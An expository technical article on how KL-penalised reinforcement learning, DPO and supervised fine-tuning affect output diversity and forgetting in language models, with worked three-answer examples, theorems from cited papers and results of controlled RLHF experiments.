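Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling. The table shows the best policy for this case and several others.

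| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | – | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 77.7% | 5.2% | 17.1% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0.003% |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 0.006% |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.05 | 67.0% | 33.0% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.02 | 9.2% | 90.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 99.93% | under 0.001% |

When A and B earn the same reward, A stays 15 times as likely as B, as it was in the reference model. This ratio holds for every value of β because both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. At β = 0.1, the chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 51% to 12%, entirely because the wrong answer is removed. A diversity metric that ignores correctness would still show a large loss.

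A small difference in reward can change which correct answer is more likely. If a grader dislikes A's formatting and gives it 0.9, the two correct answers are equally likely when 15e^(−0.1/β) = 1, which gives a β of about 0.037. A is more likely above that value, and B is more likely below it. At β = 0.01, A has almost no probability, even though it is correct and its reward is only 0.1 lower.

### Forward and reverse KL

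The second form of the objective shows that RL minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π\*), which averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL divergence, KL(π\*‖π), averages over samples from the target.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe supervised fine-tuning as minimising a forward KL divergence. If p is the distribution that the demonstrations come from, the expected SFT loss is

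$$-\sum_y p(y)\log \pi(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi),$$

where H(p), the entropy of the demonstrations, does not depend on the model. Suppose half the demonstrations for the three-answer prompt give A and half give B. The reference model's expected loss is 1.86 nats, the lowest possible loss is 0.69, and the difference of about 1.17 is the forward KL divergence. Training aims at an even split between A and B, even though B was rare in the reference model. If every demonstration gives B, training aims at 100% B.

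SFT can therefore make a rare answer common, which KL-penalised RL cannot do when the rewards are equal. It can also eliminate a good answer that nobody demonstrated. When a dataset has one demonstration per prompt, any variety that survives probably comes from stopping training early and from the different choices demonstrators made on similar prompts.

SFT and RL can share a target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that SFT on samples from RL's optimum, π\*, would minimise the forward KL divergence to π\*. Drawing exact samples from π\* is generally impractical, but some methods approximate it by sampling many responses and fine-tuning on those with high rewards.

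### Deriving DPO from the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss by using the formula for π\* in reverse. Instead of computing the best policy for a given reward, they asked which reward would make a given policy the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π\* and maximises the probability of the recorded preferences:

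$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad h(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here h is how much training has changed a response's log-probability, and y_w and y_l are again the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is derived from the same optimum, so DPO has the same effect on variety. If people choose A and B equally often, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays 15 to 1 here too.

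Suppose instead that 70% of people prefer B to A. The odds in favour of B are 7 to 3, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is log(7/3), and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of B to A by (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 1 this factor is 7/3. At β = 0.1 it is about 4,800, which makes B about 320 times as likely as A. The optimal policy then produces A only 0.3% of the time, although 30% of people prefer it.

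### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues first consider the case with no penalty. Expected reward is the average reward across responses, weighted by their probabilities. Moving probability from a lower-scoring response to the highest-scoring one raises this average, so the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the highest score, any split of probability among them is equally good, but a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

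Better exploration would not solve this problem, because the best policy would be the same even if the model had tried every possible response. A perfect reward would not solve it either. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if one response is the best, a developer would not want a language model that can produce only that response.

Their account of the penalty treats π\* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response. In the three-answer example, the rewards are overwhelming evidence for A over C but don't distinguish A from B, so the prior odds of 15 to 1 between A and B remain. A smaller β makes the same rewards count as stronger evidence. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives a case where the correspondence is exact. If the reward is the log-probability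 that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the best policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

On this view, fine-tuning means choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and either step can go wrong. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because it matches a target, not because it maximises reward. They note that RL without the penalty degenerates, while methods that fit a target distribution without RL work well. They even ask whether RL is the wrong framework for aligning language models.

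Korbak and colleagues concede that a single best answer may be enough for someone who wants a translation or a summary. They add that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that some methods improve accuracy by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

A more general reply is that anyone who values diversity should put it in the objective. Someone who wants ten story ideas can reward a set of ten for how much its members differ, and someone who wants ten attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. Staying close to a model of web text is an indirect way to achieve either. The penalty would still help keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it would no longer be needed to preserve variety. The counterargument is that nobody can write down everything they want from a text, and a pretrained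 model already contains much of what the reward leaves out.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put variety in the objective by giving it a separate entropy term. If that term has weight η, the best policy, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive, is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

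The exponent on the reference probabilities flattens them. With β and η both at 0.05 and equal rewards for A and B, the ratio of 15 to 1 becomes √15 to 1, or about 3.9 to 1, and B's share rises from 6% to about 21%. The flattening applies to every response, so rare responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly also become more common.

### Why the target is often narrow

Many explanations of lost variety rely on the direction of the KL divergence. In a standard illustration, the target has two separate humps and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one hump, because reverse KL heavily penalises samples that fall in the gap. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both, because forward KL heavily penalises leaving either hump uncovered. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (a mode is one of the humps)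 and forward KL as "mass-covering".

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition is misleading for flexible models. In the bell-curve example, the two divergences lead to different fits because a bell curve can't match the target. When a model can match the target, both divergences reach zero at the same distribution, which they confirmed in a small simulation. For the three-answer prompt, a model that can set the three probabilities freely will end at 93.75% A and 6.25% B whichever divergence it minimizes.

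Changing the direction of the penalty itself does not guarantee variety either. If the penalty is β·KL(π_ref‖π), the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

provided that the reference model gives some probability to a top-scoring response. Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, this gives 90.6% A, 6.0% B and 3.4% C. More errors survive, and A is still 15 times as likely as B.

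The variety of a well-trained flexible model therefore depends mainly on the target, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe its shape with a ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

They conclude that two common settings specify a narrow target. One combines a weak penalty with varying rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common and which Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely responses makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a number with 44 digits. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 was larger but still small for a learned reward. With that reward, a difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer one response to the other, yet the optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁵, about 148. If a reward model slightly favours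 some stock opening on every prompt, the same multiplication would also reduce across-input diversity.

The other setting is verifiable rewards, where all correct answers earn the same reward and the reference model strongly favours some of them. Weakening the penalty does not make the rare correct answers more likely relative to the common ones, because β cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. In one simulation with two high-reward regions, the formula predicted that the preference would switch at a β of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

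*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It reasons that the exponential is never zero, so every response possible under the reference model keeps some probability. This is formally true, but a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ will never appear in practice.

"Designed to mode collapse" fairly describes RL with a weak penalty and varied rewards, but it fits equal rewards less well. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and the reference model in the three-answer example already fails that test. Training keeps the balance between A and B exactly as it was. That could satisfy someone who wants RL to preserve existing variety, but making all good answers about equally common requires changing the reward, as GX-Chen and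 colleagues do with their method, MARA.

### Binary rewards and limited models

When every reward is 0 or 1, maximising reward alone does not determine a single policy. If A and B are both correct, a policy scores 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B or mixes the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that adding a small KL penalty favours one of these policies. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out. If the reference model answers A 60% of the time and B 4% of the time, the filtered model answers A 93.75% of the time and B 6.25%. Of all policies that are always correct, this one is closest to the reference model, with a reverse KL divergence of −log 0.64, or 0.45 nats.

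Dymetman also converts β into a more meaningful quantity, the share of correct answers that the optimum would give. For the same β, this share varies with how often the reference model is already right. To reach 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.46 if it is right half the time. In the three-answer example, where the reference model is right 64% of the time, a β of 0.62 would be enough.

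The filtered model would be good for variety, but a language model may be unable to represent it. A model can easily learn to give one correct answer every time, because that answer is a single path through the tokens. To match the filtered distribution, it must get the proportions right at every branch and exclude every path that ends in an error. For some models and some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can do this exactly. Dymetman argues that training with a small β then favours the policy that is most often correct among those the model can represent, and that such policies tend to concentrate on a few answers.

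In a small example of this argument, each response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. It can reliably produce valid sequences only by restricting what it writes, for instance by copying the previous token. At β = 0.2, the trained model produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone in 97% of cases. The filtered model would give about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

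Dymetman attributes this result to reverse KL, because a model of the same kind fitted by forward KL stayed much closer to the filtered distribution. But the forward-KL model produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely above the 35% before training. In a model this limited, accuracy and variety conflict, and a small β favours accuracy.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument applies to models that can match the target, and Dymetman's to models that cannot, so both can be right. It is unclear whether a large language model working on mathematics can match the target, and an example with 27 possible responses is not enough to determine this.

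*ARMOR* (2026) still gives the mode-seeking explanation for full-scale training. It reports that raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence from the reference model, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly and stayed far larger. A large forward divergence doesn't necessarily mean that training has discarded good answers. At the three-answer optimum with equal rewards and β = 0.1, the forward divergence is 3.2 nats and the reverse is 0.45, because the wrong answer has become so rare. But raising β to 0.2 cuts the forward divergence to 1.4 nats and barely changes the reverse, which is the opposite of the pattern in *ARMOR*. The exact optimum therefore doesn't explain that pattern, which could come from limits of the model or from the course of training.

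### Why training can miss the optimum

Real training can end up far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. At any β above zero, the best policy keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured.

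Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely reason. They analyse a simplified policy with one adjustable number, or logit, per answer, which follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j,$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the likelier one appears in more samples and so receives a larger total update. In the three-answer example, A and B both start with an advantage of 0.36. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.216 for A and 0.014 for B, so A pulls ahead. If training follows this equation from the reference probabilities, A is about 105 times as likely as B by the time C has fallen to 1%, and about 330 times as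 likely when C reaches 0.1%. The process slows as the errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as unavoidable whatever the regularisation, but their theorem covers only expected reward. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its reference value, but only weakly when β is small, which may be why the 1-or-2 runs collapsed despite the penalty. Even a model that can represent the filtered distribution may not reach it. When Dymetman removed the restriction on the three-token model, training at a very small β still collapsed because the early updates favoured accuracy so strongly. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

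Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend this kind of analysis to GRPO and two of its variants in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. Under assumptions about the learning rate and response length that they consider typical, they prove that nearly all the probability is likely to end up on one strategy within a limited number of steps. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to β. This second result follows from the exponential in the optimum and does not apply when the two rewards are equal.

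Other runs stop well before the optimum, and some have no fixed optimum to reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the policy has drifted a chosen distance. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a GRPO run with β set to zero. It also notes that the first work to apply RLHF to language models continually adjusted β to keep the divergence near a chosen value, so the optimum moved during training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why reward rose with the square root of the divergence in Bai and colleagues' runs.

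A run's accumulated divergence from the reference model also limits how narrow its policy can be. A policy that always gives the same response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y) nats. For a 100-token response with a typical probability of one half per token, that is 69 nats, so a policy that has moved only 10 or 20 nats cannot be repeating such a response word for word. But it could easily produce the same idea every time. If the reference model expresses that idea in 5% of its responses, expressing it in all of them requires a divergence of only 3 nats.

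## What the mathematics says about forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that RL erases old abilities more slowly than supervised fine-tuning does in language models, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same. This might seem surprising, because KL-penalised RL minimises a reverse KL divergence, which has a reputation for abandoning modes. Several mathematical models, small enough to solve or simulate, offer explanations.

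### A simulation with two bell curves

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem to probability distributions over a single number. Their ideal policy is a mixture of two bell curves. Three quarters of the probability lies in an "old" mode centred at −3, which represents what the model already knows. The rest lies in a "new" mode centred at 3.5, which represents the task it has to learn. They measured retention as the fraction of the old mode's area that the trained policy overlaps, and learning as the same fraction for the new mode. Each run stopped once the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

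The simulation models SFT as forward KL, trained on samples from the new mode, and RL as reverse KL, trained on the policy's own samples.

In one version, the policy is a single bell curve that starts almost exactly on the old mode. By the time the curve has gained 0.9 on the new mode, it has lost 0.64 of the old overlap under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. This matches the usual intuition that forward KL causes less forgetting. The new data lies far from the curve's centre, so forward KL widens the curve while moving it, and the wider curve still covers part of the old mode.

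The order reverses when the policy has two components, and reverse KL forgets less. Chen and colleagues placed one component near the old mode, at −3.5, and the other at 0.5, part of the way to the new mode. With a learning rate of 0.15, forward KL reached the required gain but lost 0.12 of the old overlap. With a learning rate of 0.01, it forgot less but failed to learn the new mode. Reverse KL, at 0.01, moved the second component to the new mode and left the old mode largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two components because it has many separate behaviours.

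Reverse KL's advantage depended on a component starting fairly close to the new mode. When the starting distance was between four and six units instead of three, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

The paper also describes the comparison's target inconsistently. Its main text says both objectives aim at the new mode, while its appendix gives the whole mixture as the target. The results suggest that reverse KL had one target for the single-curve policy and another for the two-component policy. A single curve sitting on the old mode would have stayed there if the target had been the mixture, because its samples would never have reached the new mode. A two-component policy would soon have lost the old mode if the target had been the new mode alone, because reverse KL heavily penalises samples where the target has almost no probability. So reverse KL probably kept the old mode because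 its target included that mode, whereas forward KL trained only on new data.

That asymmetry may be fair to SFT. The optimum of KL-penalised RL is the reference model reweighted by reward, so it can include old behaviour, while demonstrations for a new task usually don't.

### Theorems about mixtures

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove theorems about this kind of simulation in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They assume that the old and new modes are Gaussians with the same covariance, that the model is a mixture of two such Gaussians, and that its old component is already correct. The model can forget in two ways. The weight w on its old component can fall to zero, or the old component can drift away from the old mode.

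SFT on new data alone drives w to zero. If the modes don't overlap and the model's new component is also correct, the forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_w) = \log\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

This is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75, 0.69 at w = 0.5, and zero only at w = 0. Any probability the model assigns to old behaviour is probability it cannot assign to the new data. The conclusion holds for any two distinct distributions, Gaussian or not.

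The collapse can take a long time, though. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan write w as a logistic function of a parameter φ and show that, under gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}[\rho_{\text{old}}(y)] - w,$$

where ρ_old(y) is the probability that the model attributes example y to its old component. With well-separated modes the first term is nearly zero. Starting from w = 0.75, the weight then falls to 10% at about t = 12 but reaches 1% only at about t = 104. A short training run could stop with much of the old weight still in place.

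For RL, the theorems assume a target mixture that gives the old mode weight α. Reverse KL is lowest when the model's weight on the old mode, w, equals α and the new component is correct. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the divergence is zero when the model equals its target. The result about drift is more informative. It shows that only samples that the model or the target could attribute to the wrong component pull on a correct old component. The bound on this pull contains the factor e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. A second term has the same form but uses the current position of the model's new component. The first factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8, so learning a very different behaviour should barely disturb the old one.

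Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, point out that this comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if a share λ of the SFT data comes from the old mode, the best value of w is exactly λ, so a dataset with 10% old examples leads to a model with 10% old behaviour. Given the same target as RL, SFT would keep the same amount. In their mathematical model, whether the old mode survives depends much more on whether the target includes it than on the direction of the divergence. This agrees with the InstructGPT study, where mixing pretraining text into the updates restored most of the lost benchmark scores.

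RL can lose the old mode too. OAPL, another method that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse, trains towards the KL-penalised optimum of a frozen reference model. With non-overlapping modes and a constant reward on each, the optimal old weight is

$$w^* = \frac{w_0\,e^{r_{\text{old}}/\beta}}{w_0\,e^{r_{\text{old}}/\beta} + (1-w_0)\,e^{r_{\text{new}}/\beta}},$$

where w₀ is the old weight in the reference model. If both modes earn the same reward, w\* equals w₀. But if w₀ is 0.75, old behaviour earns 0, new behaviour earns 1 and β is 0.1, w\* is about 0.014%. RL protects old behaviour only as far as the reward tolerates it.

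Sampling can cause forgetting even when the target includes the old mode. If w has fallen to 1%, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, and the update then resembles training on the new task alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest adding some old examples to each batch and reweighting the samples to keep the average gradient the same. Replacing 5% of the batch with old examples would cut that chance to about 2%.

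### Why policy gradient might stay close to its starting point

Shenfeld and colleagues have an explanation that doesn't require the old behaviour to be part of the target. Many policies can solve a task perfectly. They prove that policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1, even with no KL penalty, converges to the perfect policy π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. They call this preference "RL's Razor".

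The proof treats training as two alternating steps. In one, the model samples responses and discards the wrong ones. If p is the current policy, S is the set of correct responses and q is any distribution over S, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)) - \log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the correct distribution nearest to p is p(·|S), which is p with its wrong responses filtered out. The other step fits the model to this filtered distribution by minimising forward KL, as in SFT. Repeating the two steps is a form of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, so the limit follows from known results about that algorithm.

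The conditions are strict. The set of responses must be finite, and the possible policies must form an exponential family, such as softmax models with one adjustable number per response. The family must also contain a perfect policy. But every policy in the family is assumed to give each response some probability, while a perfect policy gives wrong responses none, so the nearest perfect policy can only be a limit of policies in the family. The model must also complete each fitting step, or its errors across all steps must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family and may not reach the nearest policy.

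Whether each fit is completed has a large effect on variety. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.60 and 0.04, and the wrong answer C 0.36. A completed fit would keep A 15 times as likely as B. Ordinary policy gradient instead takes one small step towards the filtered distribution and then samples again. According to Sinha and colleagues' equation, A is about 330 times as likely as B by the time C has fallen to 0.1%. Training has then almost eliminated B, but the policy is only 0.49 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.45 for the nearest perfect policy, so the theorem's claim about distance nearly holds.

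The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL from the empirical finding it is meant to explain. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rises with KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(π‖π₀), the direction in the theorem. KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for a perfect policy if the starting model ever gives wrong answers, so it can only be used to compare policies that still make some errors.

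This mismatch is probably not serious, because at any fixed error rate both directions favour the policy that keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct answers. A bigger gap is that the theorem concerns distance on the new task's prompts, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic account of why a larger shift on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge.

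### The nearest policy is not the most varied

The table compares four policies for the three-answer prompt. All of them are always correct, and the KL divergence is in the theorem's direction.

| Policy | A | B | KL from the reference (nats) | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL's optimum as β approaches zero | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0.45 | 12% |
| SFT on A alone | 100% | 0% | 0.51 | 0% |
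| SFT on half A, half B | 50% | 50% | 1.17 | 50% |
| SFT on B alone | 0% | 100% | 3.22 | 0% |

The identity from the proof splits each distance into two parts. Every perfect policy must move at least −log 0.64, or 0.45 nats, to eliminate the wrong answer. The rest comes from changing the balance between A and B, and is 0.06 nats for the policy that gives only A, 0.73 for the even split and 2.77 for the policy that gives only B.

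The most varied policy is more than two and a half times as far from the reference model as the nearest policy. If forgetting rises with this distance, a developer who makes rare good answers more common should expect more forgetting. Staying close to the reference model doesn't guarantee variety, because a policy that always answers A is only 0.06 nats farther away than the nearest policy.

The order is the same when KL is measured in the other direction. If each policy keeps a 1% chance of any answer it would otherwise never give, the distances become 1.01, 1.05, 1.30 and 3.62 nats.

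SFT can therefore end up close to the reference model or far from it, depending on the demonstrations. Demonstrations of A, the correct answer that the reference model gives most often, move the model only slightly further than RL's optimum does, while demonstrations of B move it seven times as far. The SFT loss does not favour the nearer of two correct datasets, and the person or model that writes the demonstrations may well tend towards answers that the reference model rarely gives.

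Researchers still disagree about how much distance matters. In two small language models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting.

### How correct demonstrations can cause errors

Liang and colleagues describe one way learning a new task can worsen answers on an old one. Demonstrations teach wording as well as content, and in their model, learning the wording alone is enough to cause forgetting, even when every demonstration is correct.

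Each prompt in the model is a list of numerical features, x, and each response is a single token. The tokens fall into two classes of equal size, such as different ways of saying yes and different ways of saying no. The same rule determines the correct class in every task, but tasks differ in the typical features of their prompts and in which wording the teacher prefers. The model scores each token by a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each token, and answers with the highest-scoring one.

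Liang and colleagues split each token's weights into the average for its class, which carries the meaning, and the token's deviation from that average, which carries the style. The model says yes when

$$\Delta\alpha\cdot x \;+\; \max_{a\,\in\,\text{yes}} s_a\cdot x \;-\; \max_{a\,\in\,\text{no}} s_a\cdot x \;>\; 0.$$

Δα is the difference between the average weights of the two classes, and s_a is the style part of token a's weights. Because this sum includes the style terms, a strong preference for one wording can change the meaning of the answer.

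For any prompt, SFT and RL change Δα in the same direction, but RL's step is SFT's step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct class. The methods differ in their effect on style. Each SFT update adds some of the prompt's features to the weights of the token that the teacher chose. Over a whole task, that token becomes associated with the features the prompts share, including those irrelevant to the answer. RL rewards all correct tokens equally, so if they start equally likely, they stay equally likely.

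Suppose a teacher always answers "yes" to cooking questions when the answer is yes, but varies between "no", "nope" and "not really" when it is no. SFT then teaches the model to associate "yes" with cooking. On a later cooking question whose correct answer is no, the meaning term might be −0.5, the style score of "yes" might be 0.8, and the best style score among the negative tokens might be 0.1. The total is −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.1 = +0.2, so the model wrongly says yes.

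The main theorem compares SFT and RL from a model that is perfect on the old task and equally likely to use any wording of an answer. It assumes that the new task's prompts have some features in common (a nonzero average) and that the teacher's most likely wording is more dominant in one class than in the other. With updates averaged over all possible prompts, RL keeps perfect accuracy on both tasks. SFT makes errors on both for some period, and errors on the old task are more likely when the old prompts resemble the new ones. The theorem guarantees these errors only up to a certain amount of training. If SFT continues with small enough steps, both error rates return to zero.

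Simulations of eight tasks in sequence gave similar results. With averaged updates, RL forgot nothing, while SFT forgot something at every learning rate. The difference disappeared when the teacher had no preferred wording or when the prompts' average was zero. With only 25 prompts per task, RL made errors too, but fewer than SFT at the same learning rate. That comparison is probably biased towards RL, because its updates to meaning are smaller at a given learning rate.

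The assumption that all wordings start equally likely is unrealistic for a pretrained model. RL adjusts a token in proportion to its current probability, so if the model produces "yes" much more often than "yeah", RL strengthens "yes" more. RL also adds the prompt's features to the weights for "yes", much as a teacher's preference would. It could therefore cause some of the same interference by reinforcing the model's own style.

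### From toy models to language models

The mixture models contain no prompts. Their old and new modes are alternative outputs of a single distribution, so losing the old mode is closer to losing diversity in the responses to one prompt than to forgetting another task. A language model can learn to answer chemistry questions differently without changing its answers about history, unless shared parameters cause interference between the two. Liang and colleagues' model includes this interference, but its responses are one token long and its features are fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too.

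None of the theorems covers errors in a reward model. "RL's Razor" assumes rewards of 0 and 1, the RL theorems for mixtures assume a target that already contains the old behaviour, and the main theorem of Liang and colleagues assumes that the reward identifies every correct answer. When Liang and colleagues simulated corrupted rewards, however, RL with averaged updates still forgot little. InstructGPT's PPO runs met none of the theorems' conditions. The reward model gave graded scores, and it could give higher scores to a style of answer that hurt the model on other tasks. The theorems therefore don't contradict the InstructGPT result that plain PPO forgot more than SFT at 175 billion parameters.

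That study also suggests that staying close to the starting model on the training prompts isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. Even a very strong KL penalty, which should have kept the policy near that model on customers' prompts, didn't fully restore the lost benchmark scores.

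## Controlled experiments on generalisation and variety

The InstructGPT study could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra human judgments it used, and the theorems describe models far simpler than a language model. Controlled experiments help with both problems by training one language model in several ways and testing every version on the same prompts. Some measure variety, and others measure generalisation, or how well a model does the task it learned on inputs unlike its training data.

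### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned LLaMa 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO then started from the SFT model, with β at 0.05. To save computation, they trained only the last fifth of the model's layers at every stage. For instruction following, they used LLaMa 7B models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained in much the same way.

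The experiments also included best-of-16, which samples 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Because best-of-16 involves no reinforcement learning, it helps to show whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning is responsible for a difference between SFT and RLHF.

The experiments tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The summarisation models, trained on Reddit posts, also summarised news articles. The instruction-following models responded to AlpacaEval, which mixes requests from other datasets, and to Sequential Instructions, a harder set in which each request contains several linked steps. One such request is to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer and chose the better one.

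RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but it was not always more robust to unfamiliar inputs. Both methods' scores fell by about the same amount from Reddit posts to news articles. Their scores also fell by similar amounts on AlpacaEval, although in direct comparisons RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher there than on familiar instructions. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF's score fell much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs move further from the training data.

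Some of RLHF's advantage over SFT probably comes from the reward model. Best-of-16 also beat SFT on every test set, and it beat RLHF at summarisation but not at instruction following. The summarisation reward model matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, so it transferred well to a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

The news result needs a larger human test. GPT-4 generally agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. But when Kirk and colleagues had people judge summaries of 25 news articles, the raters preferred the RLHF and SFT summaries to the references equally often, 30% of the time. GPT-4 chose the RLHF summaries over the references 24% of the time and the SFT summaries 8% of the time. With so few articles, the discrepancy could easily be chance.

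The instruction-following comparison has a different weakness. The reference answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model whose answers the SFT model had been trained to imitate. An SFT model that imitated them perfectly would win only half of its comparisons, while the RLHF model was not limited to that rate.

### Less variety for each prompt

In the summarisation task, RLHF had much lower per-input diversity than SFT, both in wording (EAD) and in embedding distance. Across-input diversity was also lower, but by much less. The natural language inference (NLI) measure showed no meaningful difference in either per-input or across-input diversity.

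The instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences on any measure of variety in early tests. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures suit short responses and work poorly on the longer ones RLHF produces. The study's evidence that RLHF reduces variety therefore comes entirely from summarisation, where one good answer is often enough.

They repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models from Meta, in five sizes. The scores for the smallest and largest are below.

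| Measure | Model size | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 125M | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Wording (EAD) | 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
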